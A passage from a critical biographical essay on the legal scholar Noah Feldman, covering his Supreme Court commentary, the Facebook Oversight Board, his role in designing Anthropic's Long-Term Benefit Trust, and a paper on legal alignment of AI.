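Witt was writing about the law of war, so he does not settle whether the Constitution let a president free slaves on his own authority. That depends on whether the Constitution had a settled meaning in 1861, and Feldman's research suggests that it did not. William Howard Day, one of the Black abolitionists Feldman restores to the history, thought the Constitution could and should be read as a guarantee of liberty. Hezekiah Ford Douglas, another, told Day that a slaveholder using the fugitive slave law would soon show him otherwise. If the meaning was in dispute, Lincoln took one side of an old argument, and "broke" is too strong a word for emancipation, though it fits the suspension of habeas corpus better.

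### The columnist on Barrett and *Roe*

Feldman was a contributing writer for The New York Times Magazine from 2005 to 2011. Since 2012 he has written a column for Bloomberg Opinion on the Supreme Court and, increasingly, technology. He writes longer essays for The New York Review of Books. In 2019 he began a podcast, *Deep Background*, in which he interviews experts on the history, science and law behind the news. Harvard Law School still describes him as its host.

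Two columns show how he reasons about the Court. In September 2020 Trump nominated Amy Coney Barrett to replace Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had died weeks before the election. Republican senators, who had refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee in 2016, were ready to confirm her. In *Amy Coney Barrett deserves to be on the Supreme Court*, Feldman (2020) called this revolting hypocrisy but treated Barrett's fitness as a separate question. He and Barrett had clerked at the Court in the same year, and he considered her one of the two best lawyers among the thirty-odd clerks. A good justice, he wrote, is an able and conscientious lawyer who decides cases in good faith on principles she actually holds. He thought Barrett met that test, even though he expected to disagree with most of her votes. He also argued that Trump would get someone confirmed, and that the country was better off with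 a strong conservative than a weak one.

In WGBH's *The Coney Barrett Nomination* (2020), Harvard Law students replied that Feldman had judged Barrett by her intellect and credentials, and that their school applauds power regardless of how people use it.

In June 2022 Barrett joined the majority in *Dobbs*, which overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion. "Modern constitutional law as we have known it ended Friday," Feldman wrote in Bloomberg Opinion's *Abortion ruling* (2022). In the same column, which also ran as Anchorage Daily News' *Ending Roe is institutional suicide for the Supreme Court* (2022), he granted the majority's premise that the states did not regard abortion as a fundamental right when they ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868. But he argued that they did not recognize a right to contraception or same-sex marriage either, and that there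 is no definitive evidence they meant to forbid segregation. In his view, a Court that protects only what people valued in 1868 therefore has no principled way to keep its rulings on those three issues.

He also mourned *Casey*, the 1992 decision that had upheld the core of *Roe*, largely out of respect for precedent. David Souter, the justice Feldman had clerked for, was one of the three justices who wrote it. Without respect for precedent, Feldman argued, nothing would restrain the majority, because judges can read history however they want.

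Feldman judged the Court by different standards in the two columns, though they do not contradict each other outright, since a well-qualified lawyer can still vote for a disastrous ruling. In 2020 he valued the Court as a place where able people on every side argue in good faith, but in 2022 he wrote that its legitimacy depends on protecting vulnerable people from majorities. If he was right in 2022, a nominee's philosophy matters as much as her ability, and senators had a good reason to vote against Barrett that he hardly considered in his first column. His practical argument is also weaker, because an able justice can do more to advance a mistaken theory than a less able one can.

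Barrett's later conduct gives more support to Feldman's judgment of her character. In June 2026 she was in the majority when the Court struck down Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Four justices, including Trump's appointees Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, disagreed with the majority on the constitutional question, according to Liberal Currents' *The War on Reconstruction*. That autumn, Trump said he regretted all three of his appointments because "they voted against me too often" (Segall 2026, *The Biggest Damn Fool Mistake*).

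### The Court in Trump's second term

Feldman now calls what the Supreme Court's conservative majority is doing a revolution. He used the word in the title of a lecture, "History and Tradition? Anatomy of a Constitutional Revolution", which the Duke Law Journal published in April 2025. "History and tradition" is the test the Court applied in *Dobbs* to decide which unwritten rights the Constitution protects.

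His view of how the justices have handled Trump has changed more than once. In February 2025 he thought Trump was unlikely to defy a court, but by July he was no longer sure. In emergency rulings, the Court had let Trump fire the heads of independent agencies and deport people to countries they did not come from. It had also limited the power of single judges to block a policy nationwide. Feldman disliked these decisions but believed the justices were avoiding a confrontation they might lose so that they could win a more important one later. Feldman (2025) concluded that "the court is doing all right" at "keeping the Constitution alive".

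Balls & Strikes, a website of left-wing commentary on the courts, ridiculed the column. Its critic argued that each concession made Trump bolder and made it harder for the justices to stand up to him later, and that the justices, who had already given him broad immunity from prosecution, showed no sign of wanting to do so. Feldman's tone soon hardened. In September, he warned in *Supreme Court Can't Keep Dodging the White House* (Feldman, 2025) that cases on tariffs and deportations would force the justices to choose between angering Trump and endorsing his distortions of the law. In July he had compared the lower-court judges who blocked Trump's orders to colonels trying to start a major war on their own, but by December he was comparing them to frontline troops, in a column headed *The Supreme Court generals failed their troops this year*.

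After the oral argument in the citizenship case, Feldman (2026) predicted in *How Originalism Will Save Birthright Citizenship* that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment would defeat Trump's order, and that Trump's own appointees would probably follow that meaning. He was right about the result, but the vote was 5–4 on the constitutional question and 6–3 on whether the order was lawful. The Regulatory Review's *Contesting the Meaning of Citizenship* (2026) reports that this was closer than most experts had expected. Brookings' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, rejects Trump order* (2026) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts relied on English common law and the public meaning of the text. Committed originalists still dissented, which counts against Feldman's prediction and supports his argument after *Dobbs* that history leaves judges free to disagree.

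The ruling fits the theory of a long game, as does the Court's refusal in September 2026 to let the Postal Service rewrite the rules for mail ballots fifty days before an election. But the justices may simply have thought Trump was wrong in those cases, and the same month they again allowed deportations to third countries. Feldman does not think the conservative revolution is over. In a preview of the new term that autumn, he described the Court as at a crossroads, at "the end of the beginning".

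### Harvard's institutional voice

In 2024 Feldman and the philosopher Alison Simmons led a working group on when Harvard should make official statements. Interim president Alan Garber had asked them to lead it because the university's statements after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 had angered people on every side. Their report, released on May 28, recommended that Harvard make no official statements on public matters that do not directly affect its core function. The university can still defend open inquiry, and its professors can say what they like. Harvard's leaders accepted the recommendations.

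The rule leaves room for argument because someone has to decide what affects the core function. A cut in research funding plainly does, but a war in which students have relatives is harder to classify.

### A theory of constitutionalism, or none

Feldman's critics say he has spread himself too widely. Some who follow his work closely told Caplan anonymously that he had squandered his talent by becoming a public intellectual too young. Others said he had not reshaped any field, though people once expected him to. Caplan thought the harshest criticism was that Feldman had built no theory of constitutionalism to rival originalism.

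Eric Nelson, a professor of government at Harvard and a close friend of Feldman, answered the complaint about Feldman's range by distinguishing "tunnelers", who dig in one spot until they have it exactly right, from "rangers" like Feldman and himself. He thinks scholars do their best work on what excites them. This is a fair defence of Feldman's temperament, but it includes no example of a discovery that his range made possible.

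Feldman answered that he does have a big theory but has never "wrapped it in a bow". He starts from Aristotle's description of man as a political animal, which he takes to mean an animal that lives under a constitution. Any constitution contains conflicting political ideas, and particular people in particular institutions fight out those conflicts. Other scholars see a constitution mainly as a place where social movements struggle for power, or as a subject for moral argument. Feldman thinks both groups miss how ideas, institutions and personalities affect one another. Seeing this requires studying all three together in their historical setting, which is why Feldman calls constitutionalism a branch of the humanities.

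This does unify the American books, but it is a different kind of theory from the one his critics wanted. Feldman explains how a constitution came to mean what it does, whereas originalism is a method for deciding cases. A judge could accept all of his account and still not know how to rule on abortion. When he does say how judges should rule, as he did after *Dobbs*, he relies on the idea of a living Constitution, which is much older than his work.

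His method also has a weakness, which the quarrel over Lincoln exposed. A historian who looks for change in the minds of a few central figures may give too little weight to everyone else. Oakes and other historians explain emancipation by the antislavery movement, the Union Army and the slaves who escaped to it, and Oakes complained that Feldman had traced it to one man's change of mind. *The Fight Makes the Meaning*, an essay in Liberal Currents, connects that fault with Feldman's record as a commentator, including his confidence that the conservative justices would not let states evade binding precedent. On this view, he paid too much attention in both cases to the reasoning of people in office and too little to the political movements behind them.

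## From free speech online to the governance of AI companies, 2018 to 2026

In January 2018 Feldman presented an essay, "The New Free Speech", to a faculty workshop at Harvard Law School. The First Amendment restrains the government, but much political argument had moved to Facebook, Twitter and other platforms that private companies own. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Feldman wrote that under American law those companies have "the complete right to regulate, censor, limit, and shape users' speech". He did not want courts to take that right away. He compared the platforms to newspapers and broadcasters in their day, and asked how free expression could survive when companies set its limits.

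In 2018 a federal judge in New York ruled that President Trump had violated the First Amendment by blocking critics from his Twitter account, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The appeals judges reasoned that Trump had made the account a public forum by using it for official announcements, and that an official may not exclude people from such a forum for their opinions. Feldman objected in The New York Times that, to his knowledge, no court had ever applied the First Amendment to a private platform. He feared the precedent would make it harder for platforms to limit fake news, harassment and hate speech.

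Jameel Jaffer directs Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the case. In a February 2020 debate with Feldman, he answered that the ruling was about Trump's use of Twitter, not Twitter itself. He added that if courts accepted Feldman's broad view of Twitter's rights, it would be hard to imagine any regulation of social media surviving.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by blocking people if they have authority to speak for the government and are using it. Later that year it recognized that a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds are protected speech. So Jaffer was right that a court can bind the official without binding the platform, and Feldman was right that platforms have speech rights. But if the government may not dictate content moderation (a platform's decisions about which users' posts stay up),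 any limits have to come largely from the platforms.

### A court for Facebook

In 2018, Feldman was staying in California with Sheryl Sandberg, a college friend who was Facebook's chief operating officer. He told Klonick (2021), in *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court*, that on a bike ride in the hills "it suddenly hit me: Facebook needs a Supreme Court." He wrote a memo proposing that social media companies create "quasi-legal systems", whose judges could cite court opinions from different countries. Sandberg passed it to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, who had been thinking about a kind of legislature with representatives elected by users.

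In the PBS interview *Noah Feldman on a “Supreme Court” for Facebook* (2019), Feldman explained why he preferred a court. Almost everyone likes free speech in the abstract, but people who hate a particular post will lobby Facebook to remove it, and a company that wants to make money tends to listen. Governments face similar pressure, and many have given the hard cases to a constitutional court that current politics cannot sway.

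In November 2018 Feldman briefly presented the idea of a court to Facebook's directors. Some doubted that it would do enough for the company's legitimacy, and others worried that it would rule against Facebook's business interests. Zuckerberg defended the idea, saying that he spent a huge share of his time on individual posts and that experts would judge them better. Facebook's corporate structure lets him decide alone, a power the court was supposed to limit, and soon afterwards he ordered the project to begin.

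In *The New Yorker*, Klonick credits Feldman with the idea, but she had earlier reported in the *Yale Law Journal* that the concept "was also in the works at ...". Both accounts can be true. Feldman supplied the model of a court and presented it to the one person who could adopt it. About a dozen Facebook employees produced the charter and bylaws, and they held workshops in six cities. In one exercise, participants considered a girl's yearbook photo with the caption "Kill All Men", which Facebook had removed as hate speech. Sixty percent of participants in New York voted to restore it, compared with forty percent in Nairobi. Feldman had told PBS that a global community needs standard rules, and the vote showed how hard it would be to agree on them.

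Facebook named the first members of the Oversight Board in May 2020, and the board ruled on its first cases in January 2021. Its first twenty members earned six-figure salaries for about fifteen hours of work a week. So that it would not pay the board directly, Facebook gave $130 million to an independent trust that manages the board. The board picks a few representative cases from a very large number of appeals. The user and the company each submit a written argument, and a panel of five members, whose names stay secret, decides the case. If the rest of the board ratifies the decision, Facebook must obey it.

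Each of the board's rulings binds Facebook on only one post. The company promised to treat identical posts in a similar context the same way where it was technically able to, but the board's recommendations on general policy are only advisory. At first, users could appeal only when Facebook had removed something, and the board could review a post that Facebook had left up only if Facebook referred it. Evelyn Douek, a Harvard graduate student who consulted with the design team, said this "stacks the deck" in the company's favour and was the opposite of what Facebook had promised.

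Limiting the court to appeals against removal matched Feldman's view that a company under pressure removes too much. Many critics had the opposite complaint, that Facebook left up conspiracy theories and incitement because they kept people on the site. A court with that limit could not address their complaint.

Emily Bell, who directs a centre for digital journalism at Columbia, objected to the board as a whole. She said that reviewing old removals does not help with "difficult editorial calls in real time", and that the board "gives lawmakers an excuse not to regulate". When Caplan asked Feldman about the criticism in July 2020, during an advertisers' boycott of Facebook, he replied that the company's troubles showed why final decisions on content should move from its executives to the board. Caplan thought he sounded like an advocate for his immediate interest. Feldman also claimed more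 for the board than its design allowed, since most decisions on content would never reach it.

The board's best-known case illustrates the difficulty. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and told the company to choose a proper penalty. The board had acted independently, but its ruling returned the decision to Facebook's executives, who settled on two years. Trump was able to return in early 2023.

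In 2021 users gained the right to appeal against posts that had been left up. The company, now called Meta, still sets policy. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech on its own authority, and the board could only criticize the changes afterwards. As of 2026 the board's rulings still bind Meta only on individual posts. Bell's charge that the board would keep lawmakers away is harder to test, because in the United States the First Amendment already largely keeps them away.

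### Ethical Compass and Anthropic's Trust

Feldman also advises companies through Ethical Compass Advisors, a consultancy he founded with the lawyer Seth Berman. Its clients have included Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, to keep its directors from putting profit ahead of safety.

Feldman was one of several designers. In a note to its announcement, Anthropic thanks Feldman, Berman, John Morley of Yale Law School, and David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers at Wilson Sonsini for help in designing the Trust and looking for its weak points. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, has a similar note. Neither account specifies which parts Feldman worked on. An early version of the Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was already in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021.

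The Trust builds on Anthropic's existing legal form, a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, which pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh those interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

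Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter to illustrate the difference in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that concern. But the corporate form gives the public no way to make them do so, because the rights to elect, remove and sue directors still belong to stockholders.

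Anthropic's solution was to issue a special class of shares, Class T, to the Trust. The shares have almost no financial value but let the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to rise as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, from one director out of five to two and then three, a majority. The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the original five, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms after consulting the company. They can ask for information, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, and they get advance notice of certain major decisions.

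Most trusts benefit particular people, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's trust instead serves the same purpose as the company, so someone else has to be able to enforce it. Its designers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

### Can stockholders overrule the Trust?

The 2023 design also let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this might defeat the Trust's purpose. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority required, and a few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach it. The investors might never need to vote, because trustees who know that investors can abolish their powers may avoid using them.

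Anthropic explained the provision by calling the Trust an experiment and writing that "it is also rare to get something like this right on the first try". A badly designed Trust or a bad set of trustees could become permanent if only the trustees could approve changes, but the Trust would protect nothing if a simple majority of stockholders could make them. The required supermajority was therefore to grow as the Trust gained power, on the theory that experience would accumulate and the stakes would rise. Drafters of national constitutions face the same choice when they write an amendment rule. Iraq's drafters took the three-province veto that the TAL had applied to ratifying the permanent constitution and used it for the first round of amendments.

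Readers of the AI Lab Watch post disputed the word "powerless". One argued that it would fit only if investors could stop the Trust easily, for instance by a simple majority, and the published accounts ruled that out. A later AI Lab Watch post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found a further protection in the company's charter as it stood in 2024. Changing the charter's provisions on the Trust required approval from at least 75 percent of the board as well as the stockholders' vote. On a board of five that means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree. The post's author still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement governing the Trust.

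In September 2026, Anthropic amended its charter to prepare for selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found nothing in the new charter that would let stockholders override the Trust, but presumed that the unpublished trust agreement still contained a way to do so. By then the Trust was entitled to elect four of seven directors, but the trustees had temporarily given up that majority by leaving one of their seats empty since May. This left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

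Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, confirms that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. It also describes a rival to the Trust's power, a single Class F share that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders receives just before the public offering closes. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date.

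The old worry about Amazon and Google looks weaker under the new structure because, according to the filing, strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is right, Anthropic's managers and their staff are the people best placed to remove the check on management. They may care more about the company's mission than outside investors do, but the Trust was meant to hold management to that mission too.

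Even without an override, the trustees' power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They cannot stop the release of a model themselves and can only choose directors who might. Because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

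The trustees have also changed. The original five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from that group in October 2026. The other trustees then were Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters most in a dispute over whether a particular model is dangerous, the kind of event Anthropic gave as its reason for having a Trust.

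### Regulation and legal alignment

Feldman has also argued for control from outside the companies, and in April 2023 he proposed a federal agency for AI in his Bloomberg column. Unlike the Oversight Board and the Trust, an agency would not depend on a company's willingness to create it. Congress has not set one up, though California and New York have passed their own laws on the most advanced models. An agency might be less independent now than it would have seemed in 2023, because the Supreme Court has let Trump fire the heads of agencies that Congress meant to protect from presidents.

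A more recent proposal concerns the AI systems themselves. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on legal alignment, the use of legal rules, principles and methods to help decide and shape how AI systems behave. Feldman is one of seventeen authors and not among the four the paper lists as lead authors or core contributors, so the paper is better evidence of a position he endorses than of his own thinking.

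In the paper, Kolt and colleagues question the legitimacy of the principles that AI systems learn to follow, since AI companies mostly write them, often with little public input. Laws in a democracy come from institutions that citizens can hold to account. They therefore propose designing AI systems to obey the rules that would bind a human in the same position. For example, a system that markets a product would not make fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud applies to software.

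Law also has methods for cases its rules do not foresee. An AI system could reason from earlier decisions, as judges do with precedent, or apply the conventions lawyers use to read ambiguous statutes. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal concepts could also serve as models for trust and cooperation. People who hire an agent or instruct an AI system need to know that the agent or system will act faithfully when nobody is watching.

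The paper does not try to settle several open questions. One is which country's law applies when the developer, the server and the user are in different places. Another is how to apply the many criminal laws that depend on intent, a concept that may not suit a machine. Designers would also have to choose a method of interpretation, and the paper lists originalism, textualism and approaches that look to a law's purpose. Feldman criticized the *Dobbs* abortion ruling on the grounds that history alone does not restrain judges. An AI system with the same latitude would not be reliably constrained by law either, so much may depend on which method designers choose. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum, to be used alongside other safety methods and government regulation.

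The argument from legitimacy also applies to Feldman's earlier work, since Facebook's charter and Anthropic's Trust are both private arrangements that the public had no vote on. He can answer that they limited companies that would otherwise have had no comparable check, and that legislatures can still act, although Bell argued that these arrangements make legislatures less likely to do so.

When Harvard made Feldman a University Professor in October 2025, the Harvard Gazette reported that he was planning a book about being human in an age of AI. The subject is related to his older work. He told Caplan in 2020 that anyone who studies constitutionalism is studying "a crucial aspect of what it means to be human".

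### Paid advice and disclosure

Feldman's work for technology companies is public knowledge. Caplan reported in 2020 that Facebook had paid him as a consultant for the previous two years, and Anthropic and its lawyers name him and his firm in their accounts of the Trust. In PBS's 2019 web extra, however, neither Feldman nor the interviewer, Walter Isaacson, mentioned payment as Feldman explained why the board made sense, although Isaacson said that Zuckerberg had asked Feldman for an idea. These accounts don't show how consistently Feldman discloses his clients in his columns.

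Feldman had probably already advised Anthropic when he wrote his April 2023 column on how to regulate AI companies, because Anthropic issued the Trust's shares when it closed a funding round the following month. Readers of the column would want to know about that work, even though a federal agency would have had power over his client.

There is less reason to think that money shaped his view of free speech online. He wrote in January 2018 that the companies have a right to control what appears on their platforms, and according to Caplan, his paid work for Facebook began later that year. His friendship with Sandberg, however, began long before.
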